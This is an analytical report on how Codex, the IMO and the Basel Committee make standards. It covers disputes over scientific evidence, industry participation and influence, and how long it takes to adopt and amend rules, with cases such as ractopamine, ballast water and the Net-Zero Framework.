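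This account fits China less well. Its delegates brought residue data, and JECFA's own calculations showed that some diets could exceed the ADI. EFSA's criticism of the human trial also has merit, whatever the reason EFSA was asked for it. JECFA knew the trial was small and thought an extra factor of 5 was enough to allow for that, whereas EFSA thought no factor could compensate for such a study. Toxicology alone cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on how much doubt is tolerable. Experts make that judgement within the risk assessment, but it is close to a policy choice.

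After the vote, the EU complained that a standard meant for everyone needs everyone's acceptance, and that a bare majority had disregarded legitimate concerns about how farmers raise animals. 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* lists China, Russia, India and Turkey among the countries on the EU's side.

Codex has rules for such concerns. Codex Alimentarius' *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*, which the Commission adopted in 1995, contains four:

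1. Codex bases its texts on "sound scientific analysis and evidence".
2. It also has regard, where appropriate, to "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade practices.
3. Food labelling helps with both of these aims.
4. Members that agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ on other considerations may "abstain from acceptance" without necessarily preventing a decision.

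Criteria added in 2001 greatly narrow the second statement. Codex should take into account only factors that are acceptable worldwide, or across a region for a regional standard, and these must not affect the scientific basis of the assessment. A dislike of growth promoters is not a factor acceptable worldwide, since 27 countries permitted ractopamine residues in meat. The Commission was therefore entitled under its own rules to adopt the limits.

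The fourth statement was meant to let members who opposed a standard abstain without blocking it, but its use is limited. It applies only where members agree on the level of protection, and after EFSA's opinion the EU could say that they did not. Codex also abolished its formal procedure for accepting standards in 2005, so it is unclear what a member now abstains from. And the SPS Agreement, the WTO's treaty on food safety measures, makes a Codex limit relevant in a trade dispute even for a country that opposed it. Opponents therefore had good reason to block the standard instead of abstaining.

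Both sides overstated their case. The limits of 10, 40 and 90 were the same in 2012 as in 2004, so neither side had changed the experts' figures, and the delay produced better data on offal.

The later vote on zilpaterol was a clearer test, because almost every member accepted JECFA's assessment of the drug. In November 2023 the Commission adopted limits for cattle by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions. According to Leprêtre, the EU had 26 votes present, about half of the opposition. Some developing countries that do not permit the drug still wanted limits to check imported meat against. The wider margin suggests that some doubters will support limits once they accept the science, but the 49 votes against show that much of the resistance had other grounds.

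During the zilpaterol dispute, a subgroup of the Commission's executive committee was trying to explain how the statements of principle should work. From 2021 it drafted guidance for chairs, with a flow chart for cases in which members agree on the science but differ on other factors. The subgroup could not agree on footnotes. Britain had proposed one for zilpaterol, stating that trade in meat from treated animals should take place only by agreement between the countries concerned. Supporters hoped this would avoid a vote, while critics feared it would create second-class standards. In 2023 the Commission left the guidance as a draft that chairs could use, to be revisited once they had more experience with it.

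### Cost per life saved at the IMO

The IMO has no equivalent of JECFA for most ship safety rules. Its main analytical tool is the formal safety assessment, which Britain proposed in 1993. A government or an observer organization usually carries out the study and submits it, and a group of experts may review it before the Maritime Safety Committee decides. The analysts identify hazards, estimate the risks, list possible remedies, compare costs with benefits and recommend what to do.

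The comparison rests on the cost of averting one death:

**cost per death averted = added cost ÷ reduction in expected deaths**

Suppose a better fire alarm costs $60,000 over a ship's life and lowers the expected number of deaths on board by 0.03 (figures chosen for illustration). The cost per death averted is $2 million. IMO guidelines have used about $3 million as a benchmark, so the alarm would pass. If it also prevents $15,000 of damage, the net cost per death averted falls to $1.5 million.

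JECFA does not consider what a residue limit would cost farmers. The IMO's formal safety assessments do include cost, which makes the trade-off between cost and safety visible but gives interested governments more to argue over. In 2002 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided, partly because of such studies, that new bulk carriers should have double sides. It dropped the requirement in 2004 after Greece, whose shipowners would have paid much of the cost, submitted an analysis in which it disputed the benefits.

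### Banks' own figures at Basel

The Basel Committee tests its proposals with quantitative impact studies. Banks recalculate their capital ratios as if a draft rule already applied and send the results to their national supervisors, who check them and pass them on to the Committee. Only the banks have data this detailed, but they also have an interest in the outcome. The studies also usually assume that a bank's loans and investments stay the same, although a new rule may lead the bank to change them.

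Even so, a study of a rule's effects can embarrass the people who wrote it. A 2005 study of 26 American banks found that Basel II would cut their required capital by about 15% overall, and by more than a quarter at half of them. US regulators postponed the new rules and added limits on how quickly capital could fall.

The Committee wanted Basel II to leave the total amount of capital in the banking system roughly unchanged, so it used its impact studies to choose a multiplier of 1.06 for the credit-risk figures from banks' own models. Members could not use that calculation to judge whether the total they had already chosen was enough to keep banks safe.

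## How industry takes part and how much influence it has

Companies supply much of the data behind Codex limits and Basel's impact studies, and they also try to shape the rules directly. At Codex and the IMO they attend as observers, organizations that may speak and submit papers but not vote. Their employees also sit in national delegations, which do vote. Banks have no seat on the Basel Committee, so they answer its written consultations and lobby their national regulators. Most researchers have counted industry attendees. Fewer have tried to measure their influence, which seems to depend heavily on the issue and on how early they got involved.

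### Observers and delegates at Codex

Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Observers* lists 246 observers, of which 59 are intergovernmental organizations, 16 are UN bodies and 171 are non-governmental organizations. The non-governmental organizations include both campaigners such as IBFAN and trade associations such as CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers. The Codex Secretariat, FAO and WHO lawyers, and the Commission's executive committee examine applications from non-governmental groups that don't already have official relations with either parent organization. Observers can put forward their views at every stage of a standard's development.

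Trade associations make up most of the observers in at least some Codex committees. In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues counted the participants in the labelling committee's talks on front-of-pack nutrition labels from 2016 to 2023. Industry accounted for 84.2% of observers, and public health civil society groups for 12.2%. Industry also accounted for 16.1% of national delegation members, while 59.8% came from ministries other than health.

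Companies favored positive label messages such as "low in salt", opposed warnings that a food is high in sugar, and asked for exemptions for products such as sports foods and baby foods. Public health groups wanted simple labels that would not confuse shoppers. Boatwright and colleagues conclude that the mix of participants at the meetings suggests a stronger preference for trade than for health. That is plausible, but counting participants can't show whose wording governments accepted, and ten associations making the same point may persuade no more delegates than one. Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the study as part of its wider work on ultra-processed food and health.

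In *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, Silva, Castro and colleagues (2022) studied how the Codex committee that deals with infant formula reviewed its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for older babies and toddlers. They used the participant lists of 11 sessions between 2009 and 2019 to sort everyone by employer. Of the 37 members that attended at least nine sessions, 30 (81%) brought people from the private sector. They made up most of some delegations, averaging 73% of France's and 68% of Germany's. Private interests made up 42% of all participants, including observers.

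Some people attended one session as observers and another as members of a national delegation. Large companies could also speak through several organizations at once. The only observer devoted to the baby food industry was the International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), an umbrella group of 22 associations. Silva and colleagues found that Nestlé belonged to all 22 and Abbott to 19. In at least four cases between 2015 and 2019, a country's only delegate to the committee worked for the food industry.

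Organizations with access to Codex do not always get what they propose. In 2025 the WHO announced that it would work on a definition of ultra-processed food, roughly, industrial products that contain little or no whole food. The International Union of Food Science and Technology, a scientific body rather than a trade association, proposed that Codex take the lead instead, and got the subject onto the agenda of the Commission's November session. According to IBFAN's *Global Trade* (2025), the EU and many countries backed the WHO, and the Commission did not take up the proposal. IBFAN itself campaigned against the proposal, arguing that Codex's duty to promote fair trade compromises its credibility on the subject.

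### Company staff in IMO delegations

The IMO has no apparent rules on who may join a government's delegation or how large it may be, according to *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, in which Psaraftis and Kontovas examined the participant list of the April 2018 session of the Marine Environment Protection Committee. That session adopted the IMO's first strategy on greenhouse gases. Delegates do not have to be citizens of the country they represent, and a company adviser may speak if the government allows it.

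Several delegations included industry members. The shares in the table are minimums, since other delegates may also have worked for companies.

| Delegation | Total | Members from industry | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 45 | 7 from the shipowners' association | 16% |
| **Brazil** | 21 | 5 from the mining company Vale | 24% |
| **Denmark** | 24 | 4 from the shipping company Maersk, 2 from the shipowners' association | 25% |
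| **Greece** | 10 | 4 from the shipowners' union | 40% |

Classification societies, private organizations that check ships against technical rules, spread their staff even more widely. DNV GL had four people in the German delegation, four in the Norwegian one and two with the societies' own international association. A Lloyd's Register employee was listed only as a representative of a professional body for marine engineers, so someone reading the list would not have known that this person worked for a classification society.

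Environmental groups use the same freedom. The Clean Shipping Coalition brought 29 people, more than any other observer and more than any of the large shipowning countries except Japan. All of them came from outside the coalition's own staff, from other campaign groups, research organizations and University College London, whose staff also regularly attend with the marine engineers.

A private company's staff can even speak for a country at the IMO. The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, is primarily responsible for the ship's compliance with IMO rules, but it can hire a company to run its registry. The Marshall Islands uses International Registries, a private firm based in the United States. In 2017 the British think tank InfluenceMap reported that the firm's staff were part of the country's IMO delegation and that the firm's payments made up about 10% of the government's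 yearly revenue, excluding aid. Statements by these delegates count as the position of the Marshall Islands.

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a registry earns its money from shipowners who can choose another flag. But a government that cares enough about an issue can evidently overrule its registry. In 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands, both threatened by rising seas, proposed a levy of $100 a tonne on greenhouse gas emissions from ships, even though most shipowners did not want one.

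### Did the shipping industry capture the IMO?

InfluenceMap's 2017 report, *Corporate capture of the UN IMO*, accused three shipowner associations of lobbying to delay action on emissions. In 2018, Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, criticized more broadly how the IMO is run. It objected that company employees in delegations could determine their government's position without being subject to conflict-of-interest rules or a code of conduct. It also said that journalists could not report freely on meetings and that non-profit observers risked expulsion if they criticized the agency or disclosed countries' views.

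Psaraftis and Kontovas accept some of this, particularly the concern about shipping companies in national delegations, but they reject InfluenceMap's method. InfluenceMap scored companies and associations by how far they supported emissions targets and carbon pricing, and deducted points for opposing stricter efficiency standards for new ships. An association may oppose a standard because it thinks the standard is technically unworkable or would make ships less safe, so a low score does not prove that it intends to delay.

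Psaraftis and Kontovas found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow the IMO talks. They think progress is slow partly because influence is so fragmented. Shipowners sent about fifty people to the 2018 session through eight associations, for tankers, bulk carriers, ferries and so on, whose interests often differ. But Psaraftis and Kontovas rely largely on their own experience of IMO meetings and describe their results as conjectures. Coordinated lobbying would also be hard to detect from a participant list.

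Greece is an example of how poorly activity at the IMO predicts results. Greek shipowners have a huge fleet, but the country sent only ten delegates in 2018 and ranked 17th in the number of papers submitted to the two main committees since 2010. Yet it won the 2004 dispute over double sides for bulk carriers.

Researchers have to attend meetings to learn how companies persuade people there. For *Inside the Blue Box*, Hendriksen (2020) spent almost 300 hours observing IMO sessions between 2016 and 2018 and interviewed delegates. Two Danish government agencies gave him access. He then used process tracing, which checks each step of a suspected chain of cause and effect against the evidence.

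In his account, companies influence the IMO mainly through technical arguments about what a rule should contain. They also point out where a draft is inconsistent with existing rules. Delegates regard such arguments as legitimate because they see the IMO's work as solving technical problems. Many governments arrive without a firm position on the details and may adopt a company's argument if it makes sense to them.

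Industry loses influence when delegates consider an issue too political. That happened in the greenhouse gas talks, where Hendriksen found that governments came with fixed positions and no longer agreed on what they were there to do. If he is right, critics have looked for industry influence where it is weakest. Companies probably have more say over an equipment test procedure, which few outsiders follow, than over a climate target in the news.

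### What leaked positions reveal about Basel

The Basel Committee publishes draft standards and usually gives anyone three months to comment. Large banks tend to send their own comments, while small ones comment through national associations. Between 2010 and 2014, only 143 of about 33,000 banks worldwide sent their own comments. The regulators who negotiate in Basel also supervise banks at home, so a bank that fails to convince the Committee in writing can still try to convince its own regulator in person.

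*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether regulators side with their largest bank. It covered 30 proposals from Basel II and Basel III, and looked at the regulators of Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, plus the EU for Basel III. The banks' positions were public, but the researchers had to find the regulators' positions elsewhere. Someone involved in the talks had apparently leaked many of them to the trade site Risk.net, and the researchers filled gaps from parliamentary documents, testimony and newspapers.

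This gave 172 cases of a regulator facing a proposal. Regulators opposed the proposal in 36 of them, and in all 36 the largest bank in their country opposed it too. But there were 119 cases in which the largest bank was opposed, and in 83 of these the regulator did not join it. The difference lay mostly in who stood to lose, as their counts show:

| When the largest home bank opposed a proposal that | Regulator opposed it | Regulator did not | Share opposed |
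|---|---|---|---|
| **hit it harder than its foreign rivals** | 28 | 8 | 78% |
| **hit large banks everywhere about equally** | 8 | 75 | 10% |
| **All cases** | 36 | 83 | 30% |

The researchers also scored each bank's comments on a scale from −2, strongly opposed, to 2, strongly in favor. They allowed for differences between countries and between proposals, since some regulators object more often and some proposals are unpopular everywhere. Each one-point move towards opposition by the largest bank made its regulator about 30 percentage points more likely to oppose the proposal. The effect was 45 percentage points for proposals that divided the large banks and too small to distinguish from zero for the others. Small banks' views made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the largest bank's view.

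Regulators' public statements followed a similar pattern. Haselmann and colleagues used software to judge the tone of about 1,500 speeches from 2009 to 2016. Regulators spoke less favorably about regulation after the Committee published a proposal that their largest bank opposed, while their tone on unrelated subjects did not change. Andreas Dombret of Germany's central bank reversed his public position on the output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. In October 2015 he called it "a reasonable approach", but thirteen months later he listed "not introducing an output floor" among Germany's aims.

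### Capture or shared information?

A regulator may side with a big bank because the bank's failure would hurt the whole economy, or because the bank has captured the regulator, which then serves the bank's interests instead of the public's. Haselmann and colleagues favor capture for two reasons. Regulators followed the largest bank just as closely as elsewhere in countries where small banks hold more of the market. And on proposals that divided the large banks, regulators followed the largest bank more closely if they had worked at a large bank for more than five years.

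The second reason, past employment, is more convincing. A regulator who cared only about stability might still follow the big bank, because one huge bank can endanger a country's financial system even if small banks together hold more of the market. Past employment is harder to explain away, although a regulator who spent years at a large bank may sincerely agree with it.

The economist Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, suggests a simpler explanation. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a rule will do, and a regulator and a bank in the same country tend to receive similar information, so they may reach the same conclusion independently. Koetter (2021), commenting on an earlier version of the study in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, raised a related possibility, that regulators learn from the consultation, as they are supposed to.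 He also noted that the study begins with the published draft rule, although regulators and banks may have bargained over it beforehand.

Where the researchers found no report of a regulator's position, they counted it as not opposed, so some of the 83 cases may include opposition that never leaked. Journalists may also have been more likely to report a regulator's objection when a big bank was complaining about the same thing, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it was.

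By the researchers' count, the Committee diluted, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. Going by their figures, this happened to all eight proposals that divided the large banks but to only three of the other 22. They blame the need for unanimity, which lets one determined regulator hold up a rule. The trading-book review (FRTB), which set new capital rules for market risk, took much longer than planned because large investment banks resisted it. The Committee dropped a proposed rule on the risk that a bank will rescue a fund it has no legal duty to support.

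Deciding what counts as dilution takes judgement. The liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of stress. The researchers list it as almost unchanged, yet in 2013 the Committee widened the range of assets that count towards it and gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. Hoshi adds that a weaker rule may be a better one, since the first draft may have been wrong or suited one country's banks and harmed another's. The study shows fairly well that large banks and their regulators tend to resist the same rules, but not that the original rules would have made banking safer.

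### Early access

Lall and Young both studied the Basel II negotiations but came to different conclusions about the banks' power. Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, argues that large banks won because they acted first. The Institute of International Finance, an association of major banks, began lobbying in November 1997 for capital rules based on banks' own risk estimates, ten months before the Committee announced that it would revise Basel I. The institute also had good contacts, as one of its founders had chaired the Committee and the chair during the Basel II talks had spent 22 years at a commercial bank.

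Bank of England staff still saw "significant hurdles" to the idea in September 1998, and the Committee's first paper, in June 1999, gave it only a few paragraphs. The second paper, in January 2001, presented it as a fully developed option. Small American banks and several central banks from emerging economies then protested that it would favor the largest banks. By then the Committee had spent years on the work, and it made only minor changes to this part before the final text of 2004.

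The securitization rules, which cover loans that banks bundle and sell to investors, changed in the same direction. In the 1999 draft, the safest securities backed by such loans had a risk weight of 20%. After industry groups lobbied, the weight fell to 7% in 2004 for banks using the advanced method. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, such a bank needed $560,000 of capital to hold $100 million of these securities, instead of $1.6 million.

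*The Distributional Consequences of International Finance* (Lall 2014) explains why early arrival matters so much in technical fields. Regulators keep in touch with the few people who have the specialist knowledge they need, so those people hear about new work before anyone else. Once a committee has drafted hundreds of pages, starting again takes too much time and work. Latecomers don't get a second chance at ratification either, because Basel delegates, unlike trade negotiators, don't have to get an agreement ratified at home. *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012) applies the argument about timing to Basel III as well.

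*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young, 2012) draws on archives and interviews with participants in the Basel II talks. Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access but finds that it did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), compares lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and conflict between businesses strongly affected the outcome.

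The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Lall concentrates on cases in which the large banks got much of what they wanted, and such cases are poor evidence of how often lobbying fails. But if conflict between businesses matters as much as Young says, lobbying early helps partly because opponents have not yet started, so the small banks that objected in 2001 might have had more success in 1998.

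### The case for industry access

Standard-setters have good reasons to involve companies, which hold data that nobody else has and know whether a rule will work in practice on a ship or in a bank. Lall, a critic of the banks' influence, accepts that regulators often depend on industry experts to write workable rules. Companies do not always want weaker rules. A bank that already faces strict rules at home has reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors, and between 2010 and 2014 banks under stricter national capital rules were more likely to comment on Basel's drafts.

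Involvement may also help with compliance, because companies that took part in the talks on a standard already know what it means and have less excuse for ignoring it. After Codex finished its new standard for follow-up formula, the industry group ISDI ran a webinar in July 2024 on how to understand and apply it. ISDI has since launched a website on methods for testing special dietary foods.

These benefits justify asking companies for evidence and letting them speak, but they don't obviously justify putting company employees in national delegations, because an observer can supply the same data and explain the same practical problems under its own name. If a small country says it has no other experts to send, other delegates should at least know who pays the person speaking.

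### Disclosure

The scientists who advise Codex must declare their interests before a meeting, while national delegates answer to the governments that choose them. At the November 2025 session, IBFAN called for stricter transparency and conflict-of-interest safeguards at Codex. Codex committee reports do list participants and the organizations they represent, which allowed researchers to count the industry's seats. IMO lists are less reliable, because a shipping company's employee may appear under the name of a national chamber of shipping. Psaraftis and Kontovas support publishing participant lists for all meetings, including working group meetings.

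The Basel Committee publishes the comments it receives but no minutes of its meetings. Anyone can read what a bank asked for in a consultation, but not what its regulator said in the negotiations that followed.

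## How long it takes to adopt and amend a rule

Codex takes about four years on average to finish a standard. That period ends when the Commission adopts the text, since Codex texts are voluntary. The IMO can bring an amendment to a binding ship rule into force within a year and a half of adopting it, but the negotiations before adoption can last for years. The Basel Committee takes time to agree on a standard, and each member then needs more time to write it into its own rules.

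### Eight steps at Codex

A Codex text starts with a project document, in which a government or a committee explains the need for the text and proposes a timetable. *Understanding Codex* (2018), by the FAO and the WHO, describes the eight steps that follow:

1. The Commission approves the work after its executive committee has reviewed the proposal.
2. The secretariat arranges a first draft, usually through an electronic working group.
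3. Members and observers comment on the draft.
4. The responsible committee considers the comments.
5. The Commission adopts the text as a draft standard.
6. Members and observers comment again.
7. The committee makes the final changes.
8. The Commission adopts the standard.

Much of this time is spent waiting for meetings. Committees meet every one to two years, so a committee that fails to agree at a meeting usually loses at least a year. The Commission met only every two years until an evaluation in 2002 led it to meet annually.

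The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual* provides two shortcuts. The Commission can skip the second round of comments (Steps 6 and 7) if the committee recommends it and two-thirds of the votes cast are in favor. It can also declare a text urgent and use an accelerated procedure, which can produce a standard within a year. Both save time on consultation, but neither helps when members disagree. The Commission can send a draft back to any earlier step or hold it at Step 8, where the ractopamine limits stayed from 2008 to 2012.

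The FAO and the WHO put the average time Codex takes to adopt a standard at 4.2 years, and at significantly less for pesticide limits and additive levels. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Strategic Plan 2026–2031* (2026) gives a newer figure, a 2023 baseline in which Codex adopted 70% of texts other than numerical limits within five years.

Two texts that the Codex Commission adopted in July 2026 took very different amounts of time. Henderson (2026), in *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*, reports that work on a standard for baker's yeast began only in 2024. Guidelines on allergen warnings such as "may contain nuts" took seven years from the Commission's approval of the work in 2019. The yeast standard covers an ingredient that many countries trade under differing physical and chemical requirements. The allergen guidelines reserve warnings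 for cases in which a company has assessed the risk of stray allergens and can't adequately control it. For that, Codex needed FAO and WHO experts to first work out reference doses (roughly, amounts so small that few allergic people would react).

Codex Alimentarius' *Why does it take years to finish a standard?* attributes the delays mainly to the search for consensus. Late documents probably add to them. The Codex manual requires working documents to be available two months before a meeting, but in 2023 only 36% met that deadline in English, and about a fifth in French or Spanish.

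Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025) describes a survey of 134 members in which rich countries were less satisfied than others with how quickly Codex produces texts. Respondents also named slow development as a barrier to using the texts. The rich countries' lower satisfaction is a little surprising because poorer countries rely more heavily on Codex texts, but rich countries may have more new products to regulate.

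### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

Under early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. As more states joined a treaty, the number of acceptances needed for an amendment grew, often beyond the number that had brought the treaty into force. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they adopted a new convention that included all of those amendments.

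The new SOLAS also introduced tacit acceptance, under which an adopted amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. A government that does nothing therefore no longer counts as refusing, but as agreeing. MARPOL has a similar procedure for its technical annexes.

| | SOLAS, most technical chapters | MARPOL, annexes |
|---|---|---|
| **Circulation before adoption** | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |
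| **Majority for adoption** | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | Two-thirds of parties present and voting |
| **Time to object** | 2 years, or a shorter period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months |
| **Objections that block** | More than one-third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage | At least one-third of parties, or parties with at least 50% of world tonnage |
| **Wait after acceptance** | 6 months | 6 months |
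| **Minimum from adoption to entry into force** | 18 months | 16 months |

The IMO finds that amendments generally take 18 to 24 months in practice, though some are as quick as the treaty allows. At a session that ended on May 1, 2026, the Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, where ships will have to use fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as September 1, 2027, exactly 16 months after the session ended. The fuel limit applies a year after entry into force.

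Blocking an adopted amendment is hard. About 108 states are party to MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution, so 36 of them would have to object within the time limit. A smaller group can also block an amendment if its members' fleets make up enough of the world's shipping tonnage. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands could probably do this with the help of one more large registry. The United States has so few ships under its flag that its objection would count for little more than one of the 36. A state that objects alone can exempt itself from the amendment, but its ships may still have to follow the rule in other countries' ports.

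### Thirteen years for ballast water

Tacit acceptance works only for treaties that states have already joined. A new treaty needs ratifications, which can take a long time, as they did for the Ballast Water Management Convention. Ships carrying little cargo pump in seawater to stay stable, then pump it out at another port along with whatever lives in it. The convention requires them to manage this water so that they don't spread invasive species.

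Governments adopted the Ballast Water Management (BWM) Convention on February 13, 2004. It was to take effect a year after 30 states with 35% of world tonnage had ratified it. Fonseca (2016) reported in *BWM Convention* that 47 states had done so by January 2016, but that their fleets made up at most 34.56% of the total. Because this was within half a percentage point of the threshold, the IMO was still checking the tonnage figures with a data company. Finland's ratification in September 2016 brought the total above the threshold. According to the legal database i-law, the convention entered into force on September 8, 2017, more than thirteen and a half years after its adoption.

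Shipowners contributed heavily to the delay. They doubted the approved treatment equipment would work reliably, and many feared they would have to replace it. Koji Sekimizu, then the IMO's Secretary-General, said in remarks reported by Seatrade Maritime that the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the main shipowners' association, had had "a considerable influence" on governments for two years. The ICS changed its position after the IMO committee passed a resolution that addressed some of these concerns.

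Once the convention was in force, governments could amend it quickly. Amendments adopted in April 2018 took effect 18 months later, on October 13, 2019. The comparison makes tacit acceptance look somewhat better than it is, because one of those amendments gave ships more time to install equipment, and few owners would have objected to that.

### Basel's two waits

The Basel Committee consults on a draft, sometimes twice, before agreeing a final text. Its oversight body then endorses the standard and sets a date for implementing it. There is no tacit acceptance, so the standard takes effect in a country only when its authorities write it into their own rules.

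The Basel Committee's standard on cryptoassets took only 18 months to go from first proposal to endorsement. The Committee published the first proposal in June 2021 and a second in June 2022. Its oversight body endorsed the standard that December, for implementation by January 1, 2025 (CMS, *BIS*, 2022).

The standard is strict on assets such as bitcoin, most of which get a risk weight of 1,250%. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, that works out as follows:

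**1,250% × 8% = 100%**

A bank that holds $1 million of bitcoin needs $1 million of capital. Digital versions of ordinary securities, and stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) that meet certain conditions, have much lower risk weights.

The Committee soon reopened the text. Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) clarified which stablecoins qualify for the favorable group and gave January 1, 2026 as the new implementation date. The Committee still excluded any asset on a permissionless blockchain, a network that anyone can help run. ICBA (2024), an association of small American banks, strongly supported that decision. Other trade groups called the standard "overly punitive" in 2025 and asked regulators to pause it. In November 2025, weeks before the new date, the Committee agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard because of recent market developments,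 according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*.

In February 2026 the Basel Committee said its expedited review was making progress and promised an update later in the year. It repeated the promise in May, six months into the review, but had still not published a proposal. The standard was final and its implementation date had passed, but banks and national regulators could not know which parts would survive the review, so regulators had good reason to wait.

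Putting a standard into national rules can take longer than the whole international process before it. The Basel Committee agreed most of the final Basel III standards in 2017, and Addleshaw Goddard's *BCBS update on Basel III implementation and cryptoasset standard* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of members expected to have all or most of them in place during 2024.

### The Net-Zero Framework

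In 2023 the IMO set a goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework, a draft new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, was its plan for meeting that goal. It would limit the greenhouse gases that ships over 5,000 gross tonnage emit per unit of energy, with a base target and a stricter one. A ship that missed a target would have to buy "remedial units", at $380 a tonne for emissions above the base target and $100 a tonne for those between the two targets. The money would go into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and to help developing countries.

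The Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The text could then circulate for the required six months before a vote on adoption in October. Because the framework amended an existing annex, it would not need ratifications and could enter into force by tacit acceptance in early 2027.

The United States had walked out of the April session and warned that it might take "reciprocal measures". *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that four US departments repeated the threats in a joint statement on August 12. It also reports that, just before the October session, the government listed the penalties it was considering for countries that supported the framework, including port restrictions, extra port fees, visa limits and sanctions.

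At the October session, opponents also pushed to require that the framework, if it passed, be explicitly accepted by two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of world tonnage, before it took effect (Atchison 2025, *IMO*, an article for the Ammonia Energy Association). MARPOL lets the committee set this condition when it adopts an annex amendment. Much the same rule had kept every SOLAS amendment from 1966 to 1973 from taking effect.

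The IMO committee adjourned its session for a year without adopting the greenhouse gas pricing framework. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Some countries that had backed the framework in April voted to adjourn, and Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained.

The motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption needed two-thirds of the Annex VI parties that voted. If countries had split the same way on adoption, supporters would have had 46% of the vote (49 of 106), compared with 80% in April. Some delegates told Argus that the adjournment was in effect a vote against the framework, while others called it "limbo" and attributed it more to outside pressure than to concerns about the text.

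Talks resumed in the spring of 2026, when nearly 100 delegations spoke on the framework and the committee set aside December 4 for the adjourned session. A working group in late November was supposed to prepare for it. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites University College London researchers who found that most states that spoke still backed the original design. But Japan and Singapore could not get formal recognition for a summary of the informal talks they had led.

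Several delegations also argued that mandatory payments fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). If that argument prevailed, supporters might need a new treaty, which would have to go through the kind of ratification process that delayed the ballast water rules.

The December vote did not take place. On November 30 the committee extended its regular meeting into the day set aside for the adjourned session, and the meeting ended on December 4 with an outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) and Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) describe the main changes.

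| | Draft approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Emission targets** | Two sets from the start | One set that later splits into two |
| **Size of the cuts** | Set for 2028–35 | Still open |
| **Options for a ship that misses its target** | Buy remedial units | Buy units or invest in projects to cut shipping emissions |
| **Entry into force** | 2027 | 2029 |
| **First compliance year** | 2028 | 2030 |

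The investment option draws on a proposal from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Companies could earn a return on these investments, so a shipowner might profit from missing its targets. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how the option would work.

Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, notes that the 2025 draft is technically still under consideration. But the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that talks in April 2027 would focus on the new text. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) gives October 2027 as the date of another important meeting. If governments approved a text in April and adopted it in October, the minimum periods would bring it into force in February 2029, so another failed session would probably delay it past 2029. Tonga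 complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights".

### What chairs control

*Breaking Through* (Prehn, 2025) offers one explanation for how the IMO settles such disputes. Prehn, who has long taken part in IMO talks and used to work for the trade association Danish Maritime, studied the Ballast Water Convention and two sets of decisions on greenhouse gases. He drew on interviews, documents and his own observation of the meetings.

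Prehn finds that the IMO decides contested questions by vote, although it claims to work by consensus, and that the chair has more influence than any other participant. The chair chooses when to seek a decision and which options to put forward. A chair can't force through an unpopular decision but can sometimes block one that most states would accept. The result may therefore match no delegation's original preference. Prehn also finds that a majority is usually not enough for the IMO to act. It tends to act only when delegates see the status quo as clearly undesirable or fear that another institution will make the rules instead, as when the United States or the EU threatens to act alone.

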